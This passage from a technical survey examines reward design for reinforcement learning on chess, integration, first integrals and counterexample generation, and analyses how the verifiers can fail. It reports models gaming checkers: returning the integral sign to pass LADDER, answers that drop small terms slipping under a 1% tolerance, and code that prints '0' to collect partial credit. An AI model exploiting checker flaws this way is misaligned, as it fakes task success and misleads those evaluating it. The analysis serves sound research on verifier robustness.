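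### How GRPO magnifies small differences

The network that provides the graded reward is itself trained and can be wrong. Its 95.4% on puzzles measures how often it finds the best move, which is little evidence of how accurately it compares two mediocre ones. A weak language model produces mostly mediocre moves, and GRPO can turn a tiny difference in their scores into a large update.

Suppose four rollouts choose moves that the network scores at 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.62. The mean is 0.605 and the standard deviation is 0.00866, so the last move has an advantage of 0.015 / 0.00866, or +1.73. One right answer among four gets exactly the same advantage under an all-or-nothing reward:

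| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.605 | 0.00866 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.62, 0.95 | 0.6925 | 0.149 | −0.62, −0.62, −0.49, +1.73 |

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. If all four moves have a true value of 0.60 and the network overrates one of them by 0.02, the update reinforces that move as strongly as if it were the only correct answer. In the bottom row, one move is far better than the rest, so the same error has little effect. The network's errors therefore do the most harm when the moves in a group are about equally good. Random errors should roughly cancel over many positions, but if the network consistently overrates some kind of move, the model can learn to play it more often.

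The bonuses for format and language can have a similar effect. They cancel out if every rollout gets them. But if the reasoning in the rollout with the 0.62 move is in another language, that rollout loses 0.1, its total falls below the other three, and its advantage becomes −1.73.

This magnification is also part of why the graded reward works. When all four moves are wrong, the all-or-nothing reward gives each of them zero and the model learns nothing, but the graded reward still produces a full-sized update towards the least bad move. Leaving out the division, as SPIRAL does, would shrink the advantages in the 0.62 example to +0.015 and −0.005. This would reduce the effect of the network's small errors, but also that of small real differences between moves.

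### Other ways to reward a move

In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues split the reward into three parts: 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move, and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chess discussions and on other models' analyses of positions. Training soon collapsed when they rewarded only top moves. With all three parts of the reward, the share of top-three moves rose from 23.4% to 40.2% when the prompt listed the legal moves. The model still solved only 10.5% of full puzzles.

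They also tried a reward based on a move's rank among all legal moves. The resulting model chose a top-three move only 12.7% of the time, less than the 14.8% expected from choosing moves at random. One likely problem is that improving from 25th to 20th place raises this reward as much as improving from sixth to first. However, this run used only 10,000 positions, compared with 56,000 for the main one, and Hwang and colleagues found that a rank-based reward ended up working about as well as one based on win probability.

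Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards taken from Stockfish and got the best results with the expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Unlike the win probability, the expected score rewards a move that forces a draw when the player can no longer win. Such a move has a win probability of 0 but an expected score of 0.5.

Their main contribution, verbalized action masking, deals with a different problem. A model often picks the same move in all eight rollouts, which leaves no differences to learn from. The method works as follows:

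1. The prompt lists the moves the model may choose from, and any other answer gets a fixed penalty.
2. If none of the eight rollouts contains the engine's best move, the training program removes the moves already tried from the list and samples eight more.
3. This continues for up to four rounds, and GRPO learns from each group.

Models trained with this method solved more puzzles than models trained with plain GRPO on the same total number of rollouts. The 3-billion-parameter model also solved more than a 7-billion-parameter model trained without the method.

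A graded reward can do worse than an all-or-nothing one. Tang and colleagues raised their model's score from 40.9% to 48.1% with an all-or-nothing reward. Giving partial credit for a wrong move with the correct starting or ending square led to lower scores, 39.3% with credit of 0.5 and 41.6% with credit of 0.2. This credit has little to do with how good a move is, so the result isn't evidence against using engine scores. But it suggests that an all-or-nothing reward works well once a model often finds the right move, and that intermediate rewards are mainly useful before then.

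### Legal moves, good moves and good games

Reinforcement learning has often been better at teaching models to play legal moves than to play strong ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Xiangqi-R1*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese chess, starting with 5.1 million pairs of positions and moves. Next came about 53,000 positions with commentary, and then reinforcement learning. The reward gave one point each for a legal move, a move close to the engine's best, and the best move itself, plus a point for correctly judging who was ahead and another for the right format. The results, in percent, were:

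| After | Legal move | Best move | Correct judgement of who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chess training | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Positions and moves | 92.2 | 19.4 | (not tested) |
| Commentary | 86.4 | 11.9 | 43.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.2 | 18.1 | 62.9 |

Reinforcement learning mostly recovered the ability to find the best move, which the model had partly lost in the commentary stage. The clearest gain was in judging positions, which had its own reward. Without that reward, the model's score for judging positions was 48.5%.

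*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary chess. Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 38% to 52%, and a version that reasoned partly in hidden states instead of words reached 61%. False claims of checkmate fell from 28 to none. But the models matched Stockfish's first choice only 9% to 10% of the time, both before and after training.

Even a real improvement on puzzles may not carry over to games, since most positions in a game have no decisive winning move. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) cautions that better puzzle solving does not by itself establish better play, and measures play separately by how much each move loses compared with Stockfish's best. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a fixed set of positions did better on puzzles, while those trained on positions from their own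 games against an engine made smaller mistakes over full games.

Another approach is to give the model access to an engine while it reasons, instead of using the engine only to set the reward. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) feeds an engine's internal activations into a language model alongside the text. During reinforcement learning, this model received higher rewards than an otherwise identical one that was given only a written summary of the engine's assessment. The tasks include predicting human moves and writing commentary, which an engine can't do alone. But the engine stays available after training, so success on these tasks doesn't show how much chess the language model itself has learned.

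## Integrals checked by numerical comparison: LADDER

A few rules are enough to test the answer to an integral, whereas judging most chess moves takes a strong engine. Integrating a function f means finding an antiderivative, a function F whose slope at every point equals f. For example, x² is an antiderivative of 2x. In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) trained small language models on integrals that a model had written, rewarding answers that passed a numerical check. Scores rose sharply, in one case from 1% to 82%. But the check accepts some wrong answers, and the paper's highest score, 90% on a university competition, doesn't measure what a model can do in one attempt.

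### Two ways to test an antiderivative

Differentiating a formula means working out its slope, and a program can do this for any combination of standard functions by applying a few rules. Integration has no equally simple procedure, and some short formulas, such as e^(−x²), have no antiderivative in terms of standard functions. So checking an antiderivative by differentiating it is much easier than finding one.

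One test uses a computer-algebra system, software that manipulates formulas. The system differentiates the model's answer, subtracts the original function and simplifies. If the result is 0, the answer is right. For x cos x, the answer x sin x + cos x passes because its derivative is sin x + x cos x − sin x, which simplifies to x cos x. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses this test in one of its 400 problem generators. The generator makes up a formula, shows the model the formula's derivative and asks for an antiderivative. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one 0 and an unreadable one −1. Because the generator starts from an antiderivative, it never has to integrate anything, and every problem has a solution.

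The weak point is the simplification, because the software may fail to reduce the difference to zero even when the two are equal. *Func-JEPA* (Moreno Arcas, 2026) had this problem with differential equations, where a symbolic test rejected 29.5% of the reference solutions in one standard set and 18.5% in another. The paper therefore used a numerical test with a tolerance of one in a million.

A numerical test checks a proposed antiderivative F of f by comparing F(b) − F(a) with the area under the graph of f between a and b, which a program can estimate closely without knowing F. This avoids simplification, but the program checks only a few places and has to allow for some numerical error. Simonds and Yoshiyama chose the numerical test because many problems outside integration allow a numerical check but have no symbolic solver. This isn't a strong reason for using it on integrals, since a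 symbolic test only needs to differentiate F.

### Practice problems written by the model

GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves. LADDER therefore has a model write easier versions of hard problems:

1. The model lists changes that make an integral easier or harder, such as lowering an exponent.
2. A program picks three to five of these changes at random and asks the model for ten variants of a problem at once.
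3. Each variant gets variants of its own, which produces a tree up to three levels deep.
4. GRPO trains the model on the variants, with a reward for passing the check and another for putting the answer in the right tags.

By default, the model kept writing nearly the same problem. Simonds and Yoshiyama got more variety by changing how randomly the model sampled words and by prompting it to think like Euler or Gauss.

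The model's variants are not reliably easier than the original. About 8% of the variants in the first experiment were effectively unsolvable, meaning that a symbolic solver needed more than five seconds. The paper's example of a tree, which has the same problem, starts from (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1), and the successive variants are x²/(x⁴ + 1), 1/(x² + 1) and 1/x². But x⁴ + 2x² + 1 is (x² + 1)², so the original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), whose antiderivative is arctan x. The first variant is much harder than the original, and the second is identical to it. Such mistakes mostly just waste computing time.

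### What the checker accepts

The checker works as follows:

1. It picks five random points between −10 and 10 and centres an interval of length 0.1 on each.
2. On each interval, it calculates F(b) − F(a) from the model's answer and estimates the area under f numerically.
3. It accepts the answer if the two numbers differ by no more than 1% on all five intervals.

If a point lies near a singularity, where the function goes to infinity, the checker picks another. It also picks new points if a check takes more than two seconds, and stops checking the answer after three retries.

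Three wrong answers show how errors get through:

| Function to integrate | Wrong answer | Share of points where it passes | Chance of passing at all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| absolute value of x | x²/2 | 50% | 3% |
| x² + 0.1 | x³/3 | 69% | 15% |
| 1000 + sin x | 1000x | 100% | 100% |

The first answer is right for positive x. For negative x the area under |x| is still positive, but x²/2 falls as x increases, so F(b) − F(a) has the wrong sign. The answer passes only if all five points are positive, which has a probability of (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

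The second answer leaves out 0.1x. On an interval centred on c, the true area is about 0.1 × (c² + 0.1), and the missing part is 0.1 × 0.1. The relative error is therefore about 0.1/(c² + 0.1), which is below 1% when c is more than about 3.15 from zero. This is true for 69% of the range, so the chance that all five random intervals fall there is about 0.69⁵, or 15%.

The third answer omits the sine. On each interval the true area is close to 100 and the sine contributes at most 0.1, a tenth of the tolerance, so the checker does not detect the omission.

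A much smaller tolerance would catch the second and third answers, and should be practical because numerical integration of smooth functions is usually far more accurate than 1%. It would not catch x²/2, which is exactly right wherever it passes, but testing 20 points instead of five would reduce that answer's chance of passing to about one in a million. The third error is probably the most dangerous in training, because a model that learns to drop small terms would get the reward every time.

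The checker can also reject a right answer. A standard antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos x) is F(x) = (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3). Its derivative is correct wherever it exists, but F drops by about 3.6 at every odd multiple of π, and four of these jumps lie between −10 and 10. If an interval contains one, F(b) − F(a) is about −3.5, while the true area is about 0.1. This happens in about 10% of checks, although the search for singularities may catch some of these cases.

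Moreno Arcas provides some evidence of how much a 1% tolerance matters on realistic problems. Func-JEPA, which was not trained by reinforcement learning, often returns approximate antiderivatives. On 92 problems from the MIT Integration Bee, an annual contest, 50.0% of its approximate answers had a derivative within 1% of the integrand, but SymPy, a computer-algebra system, could verify an exact answer for only 35.9%. On one set of generated integrals, the figures were 76.0% and 19.5%. These results show that getting within 1% is much easier than being right, but they are not error rates for LADDER's checker, which tests closeness at five points instead of over a whole interval.

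### The integral sign as an answer

Early in the project, Simonds and Yoshiyama found that models could pass by returning trivial answers, such as the integral sign itself. They don't explain why this worked, but it was probably because mathematical software accepts an unsolved integral as a valid expression and evaluates it numerically. The checker would then be comparing the area with itself. Differentiating the answer wouldn't catch this either, because the derivative of the unsolved integral of f is f.

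The answer is in a sense correct, since the integral of f is an antiderivative of f. The check was incomplete because it tested whether the answer had the right values, but not whether the model had done any integrating. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters that reject the integral sign and other degenerate answers. These filters only stop tricks that somebody has noticed, and they don't catch a dropped sine.

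### From 1% to 82%

The first experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a model from Meta with 3 billion parameters. Simonds and Yoshiyama collected 110 university-level integrals that OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve and Llama could not. They set 100 aside as a test and had about 500 variants written for each of the other ten. Only five of the roughly 5,000 variants exactly matched a test problem. The results were:

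| Method | Test score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 1% |
| Untrained, best of ten attempts | 2% |
| Trained on the ten original problems | never above 3%, then 0% |
| Trained on the variants | 82% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 250 steps. Giving the untrained model ten attempts barely helped, so the training did more than make it consistent on problems it could already solve fairly often.

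Some of the gain may still come from learning notation rather than integration. Models had to write answers in SymPy's notation, in which x² is x**2, and a correct answer in the wrong notation fails. *RLSR* (2025), which trained a model on LADDER-style integrals, added a manual review because its untrained model was poor at writing valid SymPy. LADDER's paper reports no such review for Llama. The 82% score also seems to come from the numerical checker, so it may include a few wrong answers.

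Training without variants collapsed within 30 steps. Simonds and Yoshiyama conclude that LADDER works because the difficulty rises gradually. This is plausible, but the two runs differed in both the number and the difficulty of their problems. The run without variants had ten hard problems, while the run with variants had thousands of mostly easier ones. A run on thousands of hard problems would have separated the two effects.

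The second experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. It trained on 9,000 variants of problems from the MIT Integration Bee's qualifying exams of 2010 to 2024 and was tested on the 2025 exam, which has 20 problems. The average score over three runs rose from 50% to 73%, about what a student needs to qualify. Most students score between 15% and 30%, though they have only 20 minutes. GPT-4o scored 42% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%. For this exam, Simonds and Yoshiyama compared the final answers with the official solutions, so the checker's tolerance shouldn't have inflated the score. But each problem is worth five percentage points, so the gain is between four and five problems, and the gap to o1 is between one and two.

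### Extra training on each unsolved problem

Simonds and Yoshiyama raised the model's score from 73% to 90% by training it again during the test, which they call test-time reinforcement learning. For each problem the model had failed, they generated about 800 variants and ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning on them, then restored the original parameters before the next problem. The model solved three or four more problems this way, each after 3 to 30 steps.

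Simonds and Yoshiyama counted a problem as solved if the model produced a correct answer at any point in those 100 steps, which is closer to pass@100 than to pass@1. A model that gets a problem right 3% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, but it would almost certainly fail if allowed only one. The 73% and o1's 80% come from single attempts. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that the comparison with o1 is only a general baseline, because o1 had no checker to signal when to stop.

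Repeated attempts also make the checker more likely to accept a wrong answer at least once. The wrong answer x²/2 passes one check in 32, but if a model submits it 100 times with fresh random points, the chance of at least one pass is 96%. The comparison with the official solutions therefore matters much more for repeated attempts than for a single one.

One of the two problems still unsolved asks for the integral of infinitely nested roots, the cube root of x times the fourth root of x times the fifth root of x, and so on. The exponents add up to 2e − 5, or about 0.4366, so the answer is x^(2e−4)/(2e − 4). A model that stopped at the fifth root would get an exponent of 0.4333, and its wrong answer would still be within 1% of the correct areas for nearly all positive x up to 10.

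There is better evidence that the extra training helped. With it, the model solved more problems than it did without it in 100 attempts per problem. When Simonds and Yoshiyama skipped LADDER and applied the extra training to the original Qwen model, that model solved none of the problems that had been solved using both. So practice on variants probably helps more than repeated guessing alone, although the evidence comes from only a handful of problems.

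Other systems have used the idea with proof checkers, where one success among many attempts is a real proof. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trains on a hard problem together with variants of it. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that a model retrained on its own attempts at a problem and at related lemmas solved difficult problems that the original model had missed with the same search budget.

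But test-time training isn't always the best use of computing power. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), the task was to write correct programs that ran faster than a reference. Test-time training succeeded 30.6% of the time, while a single sample from the unchanged model succeeded 53.3% of the time, and at least one of 16 samples succeeded 99.9% of the time. The unchanged model was already good at that task, whereas LADDER used test-time training only on problems the model had failed.

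### Practice problems with a guarantee

A later project replaces the model's judgement of what is easier with rules. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFY-RL*, work on differentiation, where the rules of calculus already break a problem into parts. To differentiate sin(cos(tan(x²))), one first needs the derivative of cos(tan(x²)), then that of tan(x²), then that of x². Each practice problem has to meet three conditions:

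- It is no more deeply nested than the problem it came from, and strictly less so when it is the inner part of a nested function.
- Its solution appears as a part of the larger problem's solution.
- It follows from the larger problem by the chain, product or sum rule.

Fifty hard problems produced 847 practice problems this way, and training went from easy to hard. The reward was 1 if SymPy could simplify the difference between the model's answer and the true derivative to zero, plus 0.1 for the right format. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 32% to 68% on the hardest level and from 57.0% to 79.6% overall. It reached 70.2% with the same problems in random order and 60.2% with arbitrary easier problems. These exact figures deserve some caution, because the paper describes a test with 20 problems per level, on which a single run could only score a multiple of 5%, and doesn't explain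 how it arrived at 32% and 68%.

Qasim and colleagues also report that 21.6% of LADDER-style variants break at least one of the three conditions, and estimate that this lowers LADDER's score by about 4.8 points. They got the estimate without training a model, by multiplying 21.6% by 22.6, the total number of points that their own model gained over its untrained version. This assumes the whole gain came from the guarantee, but some of it would presumably have come from any practice at differentiation. Breaking a condition also isn't necessarily harmful, because an easier integral can teach a useful technique even if its solution is not part of the solution to the harder one.

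The guarantee doesn't hold for integration, where using the sum rule to split an integral can produce parts that are harder than the whole. For example, the antiderivative of e^x ln x + e^x/x is e^x ln x, but neither term has an antiderivative in standard functions. Qasim and colleagues leave integration to future work.

Zeng and colleagues control difficulty by formula length, starting with very short formulas and moving to longer ones once the model solves 90% of the problems at the current hardest level. This avoids LADDER's unsolvable variants, but generated integrals may differ from the ones people write. Moreno Arcas tested an older integration network, by Lample and Charton, that had trained only on generated problems. It solved 97.5% to 99.5% of problems of the kinds it had trained on, but only 56.5% of those from the MIT Integration Bee. LADDER probably has an advantage here because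 its variants start from real exam problems.

### Computer algebra as the reward

*FISolver* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a symbolic test for a related task. The model is given equations for how x and y change over time and has to find a first integral, an expression that stays constant as x and y change. For example, if x changes at the rate y, and y at the rate −x, then x² + y² is a first integral. The checker calculates the expression's rate of change and tests whether it simplifies to zero.

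A constant such as 7 also passes this check, because it never changes. The reward function therefore treats any expression with fewer than two variables as invalid. An expression such as sin²(x + y) + cos²(x + y), which always equals 1, would still pass unless the program simplified it first.

A correct expression earns 100 points. A wrong one earns up to 50, depending on how many symbols separate it from a known solution: about 45 points if one symbol is wrong and 18 if ten are. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from 400,000 examples by supervised fine-tuning. Its scores on the standard test set, in percent, were:

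| Training | Best of 5 candidates | Best of 70 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 43.2 | 72.7 |
| Then all-or-nothing reward | 45.1 | 49.5 |
| Then reward with partial credit | 49.0 | 74.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward improved results slightly with five candidates but made them much worse with 70. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety, with the model producing 70 versions of much the same answer. This resembles pass@k inversion, and the partial credit seems to have prevented it. But an all-or-nothing run on harder training problems still scored 71.1 with 70 candidates, so the reward alone doesn't explain the drop.

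Symbolic checkers can also fail before they do any mathematics. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), the audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, found that hard algebra was rarely the reason checkers rejected harmless rewrites of a correct answer. In the default set-up of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, 93.0% of the wrongful rejections came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the formula. Another checker, which falls back on SymPy, returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites but accepted all the others.

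That second checker was also the one that accepted answers off by 1 for values of 10,000 or more, because it allows a relative error of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. LADDER's 1% tolerance would allow the same error for values of 100 or more.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject more right answers as models get stronger, while checkers that are themselves language models can more easily be manipulated into accepting wrong ones. The training described in *CWM* (2025) reduces wrongful rejections by accepting an answer if either Math-Verify or a second, SymPy-based program finds it equal to the key. However, this also accepts a wrong answer if just one of the programs mistakenly matches it to the key. Combined this way, Xin's two checkers would accept 10,001 when the key is 10,000, although Math-Verify alone rejects it.

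## Counterexamples checked by generated programs: SymCE

One program can check every integral, because the test is always the same. A counterexample has to disprove a particular statement, so each false statement needs its own checker. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, had a language model write these checkers. Their dataset, SymCE, contains 4,707 false conjectures from undergraduate algebra and real analysis, each with a Python program that tests proposed counterexamples. Reinforcement learning with these programs raised a small model's success rate from 30% to 50%. The training also changed how readily the model recognized true theorems, by an amount that depended on how the reward treated failed attempts.

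### From a theorem to a reward

A theorem says that every object meeting certain conditions, the hypotheses, has a certain property, the conclusion. Zouak and colleagues make false conjectures by deleting one hypothesis. For a simple illustration, take the theorem that a whole number is odd if it is prime and greater than 2. Deleting "greater than 2" leaves the false conjecture that every prime is odd. A counterexample must satisfy the remaining hypothesis and break the conclusion, so it has to be an even prime. The conjecture then goes through these steps:

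1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a program with one test for each remaining hypothesis and one for the broken conclusion. Here it would test whether the number is prime and whether it is even.
2. A DeepSeek model writes a one-sentence description of the expected format, in this case a Python integer.
3. The model in training proposes an object, or answers NONE if it finds no counterexample.
4. The program runs its tests, typically in about 0.13 seconds, and a formula turns the results into a reward.

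The formula is

R = α(h/n) + βc + γp − δa − εu

where n is the number of remaining hypotheses and h is the number that the object satisfies. The other letters are 1 or 0: c is 1 if the object breaks the conclusion, p if the program can read the answer, a if the answer is NONE, and u if the program can't read the answer. Zouak and colleagues compare two sets of weights. The graded reward uses α = 0.25, β = 0.65, γ = 0.10, δ = 0.30 and ε = 1. The sparse reward sets β and ε to 1 and everything else to 0. For the conjecture about primes, this gives:

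| Answer | Prime? | Even? | Graded reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | no | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | no | 0.35 | 0 |
| 9 | no | no | 0.10 | 0 |
| NONE | | | −0.20 | 0 |
| unreadable | | | −1.00 | −1 |

The second row shows a flaw in both rewards. The number 8 is not prime, so it cannot refute a claim about primes, yet it earns 0.75 under the graded reward and the maximum under the sparse one. The paper presents the sparse reward as depending only on the outcome, but that outcome is that the conclusion fails for the object, whether or not the object satisfies the hypotheses. The paper's discussion section describes this reward the same way.

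The final test was stricter and required an answer to satisfy the hypotheses as well as break the conclusion. After reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's answers broke the conclusion, but only 50% were full counterexamples. The other 11% violated a hypothesis, as 8 does. For the untrained model both figures were 30%, so almost every object that broke the conclusion was a real counterexample. A reward that ignores the hypotheses would probably produce this gap, although the imitation stage in between may account for some of it. The fix looks easy, since the programs already test every hypothesis and the sparse reward could require h = n.

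### Results on false conjectures

Zouak and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned it on correct counterexamples, and then applied GRPO to 3,506 conjectures with four rollouts each. The test consisted of 201 other conjectures. The results of the main run were as follows, in percent, with intervals that follow from the number of test problems:

| Model | One attempt | 95% interval | At least one of eight |
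|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 24–36 | 49 |
| After imitation | 35 | 28–41 | 64 |
| Then graded reward | 50 | 43–57 | 68 |
| Then sparse reward | 50 | 43–57 | 67 |

The improvement from reinforcement learning is clear, but the five-point gain from imitation could be chance. Over four runs with different random seeds, the graded reward averaged 49% and the sparse reward 46%, so the two performed similarly on this test.

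Imitation shows a different pattern in the last column, where it raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 15 points. Reinforcement learning added only three or four more, so it mostly made the model more reliable on conjectures it could already disprove with several tries. Some of the earlier gain came from better formatting, because 55% of the untrained model's answers lacked the required tag.

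Six commercial models scored between 42% and 58% on the same test. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the checkers, scored 43%, while the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 58%. The scores probably depend on answer length and Python syntax as well as mathematics, so the ranking is weak evidence of mathematical ability.

### The model that called true theorems false

Zouak and colleagues also gave the models 347 true theorems. In one version of this test, the prompt asked for a counterexample as in training, and the right answer was NONE. In the other, it asked directly whether the theorem was true. The percentages of right answers were:

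| Model | Asked for a counterexample | Asked whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27 | 36 |
| After imitation | 0 | 21 |
| Then graded reward | 34 | 73 |
| Then sparse reward | 65 | 84 |

Every example in the imitation stage was a counterexample to a false conjecture, so the model learned to produce counterexamples even to true statements. Given a true theorem about when a limit of continuous functions is continuous, it offered the functions xⁿ on [0, 1], which have a discontinuous limit but don't converge in the way the theorem requires. When asked directly, the model called 70% of the true theorems false. The fall to zero occurred in all four runs and also with Google's Gemma-3-4B.

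The untrained model scored low because it often didn't finish its answers. On the direct question, it ran out of space before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems, and called only 2.6% of them false. When it did give a verdict, it was right about 93% of the time. The paper claims that reinforcement learning took the model beyond its original ability, but the improvement may mostly be that the trained model finishes its answers. Under a laxer scoring rule, which took the last "true" or "false" anywhere in the text as the verdict, the untrained model scored 86% on the counterexample prompt and the sparse model 69%. That rule also counts unfinished reasoning as a verdict, so 86% is surely too high. The score after imitation is zero under both rules.

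The gap between the two rewards is well supported on the counterexample prompt, where it averaged 33 points over four runs. It was just as large on theorems whose altered versions had not appeared in training. But on the direct question it averaged only four points, and in one run the graded reward did better. The choice of reward seems to affect mainly how readily the model answers NONE, and much less how well it can judge a theorem.

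Because of that willingness, the sparse model also wrongly answered NONE to 10% of the false conjectures, compared with 2% for the graded model. One of them concerned the simplest polynomial equation satisfied by √a + √b. The original theorem says this equation has degree four if none of a, b and ab is a square, and the conjecture dropped the condition on a. The sparse model answered NONE, while the graded model disproved the conjecture with a = 1 and b = 2, since 1 + √2 satisfies x² − 2x − 1 = 0, which has degree two.

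### Partial credit or the penalty for giving up?

Zouak and colleagues blame the partial credit given for hypotheses. Under the graded reward, a wrong object can earn up to 0.35 while NONE earns −0.20, so the model learns to always propose an object. Under the sparse reward both earn 0, which they say steers the model towards NONE when it is uncertain.

The first half of this explanation is incomplete, because the difference of 0.55 has two sources. Partial credit contributes 0.25 and the penalty for NONE contributes 0.30. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so either one could be enough by itself. Suppose three of the four rollouts propose wrong objects that satisfy all the remaining hypotheses, and the fourth answers NONE:

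| Reward | Each wrong object | NONE | Advantage of NONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0.35 | −0.20 | −1.73 |
| Graded, no partial credit | 0.10 | −0.20 | −1.73 |
| Graded, no penalty for NONE | 0.35 | 0.10 | −1.73 |
| Sparse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Comparing only the first and last rows can't show which term did the damage. Training runs for the middle two would.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that the reward for giving up matters even without partial credit. They trained models on multiple-choice medical questions with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied only the reward for "I don't know". At rewards of −0.5, −0.25, 0 and 0.3, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave that answer 0%, 6.5%, 16% and 41% of the time. The tests had only about 100 questions, but a smaller model went from 0% to 100% over the same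 range.

A different problem with the second half of the explanation is that equal rewards give a wrong object and NONE the same advantage, so they don't push the model from one to the other. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave wrong answers and abstentions the same reward on factual questions, and abstention quickly fell to almost nothing. It survived when abstaining earned a higher reward than a wrong answer. But *KARL* (2026) reports that any such bonus gives abstention a positive advantage when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and that models can end up always abstaining.

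NONE may have recovered under the sparse reward because of the penalty of −1 for unreadable answers, which Wei and colleagues' equal-reward scheme did not have. Proposing an object means writing Python that might fail, whereas NONE is unlikely to be unreadable. If the chance of an unreadable answer is higher than the chance of breaking the conclusion, NONE has the better expected reward. The model could then favor NONE on hard conjectures for reasons that have little to do with recognizing truth. This is only a guess, but a run without the penalty could test it.

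Partial credit can do harm in other settings. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to program earned 0.2 for code that ran without an error but gave wrong output, and 1 for code that passed every test. It learned to collect the 0.2, for instance by writing programs that ignored the problem and printed "0", and fewer of its programs passed every test. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Training can stall on partly correct outputs if the model starts out much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. After imitation, 31% of the SymCE model's answers satisfied the hypotheses but did not violate the conclusion, and 35% were full counterexamples. Because the two were about equally common, it makes sense that partial credit didn't lower the success rate.

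### How reliable are the generated checkers?

To test the checkers, one of the paper's authors judged 177 answers that the trained models had given on test conjectures. The checkers had accepted 101 of them and rejected 76. The author agreed with 97.7% of these verdicts, disagreeing with two acceptances and two rejections.

These figures show that 2.0% of the accepted answers were wrong and 2.6% of the rejected ones were right. A false-positive rate is something else: the share of all wrong answers that the checker accepts. Likewise, the false-negative rate is the share of all right answers that it rejects. Both depend on how many answers the checker accepts overall. If the audit's percentages held at every level of acceptance, the rates would be:

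| Share of answers accepted | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 15% | 0.3% |

On hard conjectures, where the checker accepts few answers, the same audit result could therefore mean that it misses about a fifth of the correct ones. The sample is also small, so two errors in 101 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%, and two in 76 with up to about 9%. Nobody outside the project repeated the judgements, and the audit covered at most 177 of the several thousand programs.

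One wrongly accepted object satisfied the hypotheses but did not break the conclusion, and another was a malformed algebraic structure. These errors are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the audit found no errors in the checkers' logic. One wrongful rejection occurred because the format description specified `Matrix` while the program required `sympy.Matrix`. In the other, the conjecture was still true after the deletion, so the model's answer of NONE was correct.

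The author also noted several rejected answers whose mathematics was sound but whose Python was faulty, and counted these rejections as correct. That is reasonable if the task includes writing valid Python, but if the aim is to find counterexamples, these rejections are false negatives. The audit's notes are too sparse to show how common they are.

Other attempts to have language models write checkers have gone much worse. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checkers for 222 tasks, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records they analysed, around nine in ten wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. The models had often tested their checkers only on solutions built on the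 same mistaken assumptions, or had never confirmed that any correct solution passed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for software, in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

SymCE's task is probably easier, because a theorem already lists its conditions and each one becomes a separate test. A known counterexample can also be used to detect a checker that rejects everything. But 2,318 of the 3,506 conjectures used for reinforcement learning have no confirmed counterexample. Some of these may be true, and some may have a checker that no answer can pass. The audit covered only test conjectures, so it doesn't show how many there are of each.

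The flaw in the reward is more serious when a conjecture is still true. No object can then satisfy all the hypotheses and break the conclusion, but one that violates a hypothesis can still earn the full sparse reward. Training would then reinforce the same mistake that accounts for the gap between the 61% and the 50%. The graded reward has the same flaw and also penalizes the correct answer, NONE.

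Auditing a model's own outputs shows how often the checker makes errors on them, but can miss errors that the model hasn't yet found. *Veritas* (2026) describes a more aggressive method, in which a language model reads a checker's code and writes answers designed to expose mistakes. A second model tries to refute each finding, and a finding counts only if the real checker gives the wrong verdict. In one set of 82 agent tasks, this method confirmed errors in 27 checkers. That count doesn't measure how much the errors harm training, so the two kinds of audit complement each other.

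### Counterexamples with a formal proof

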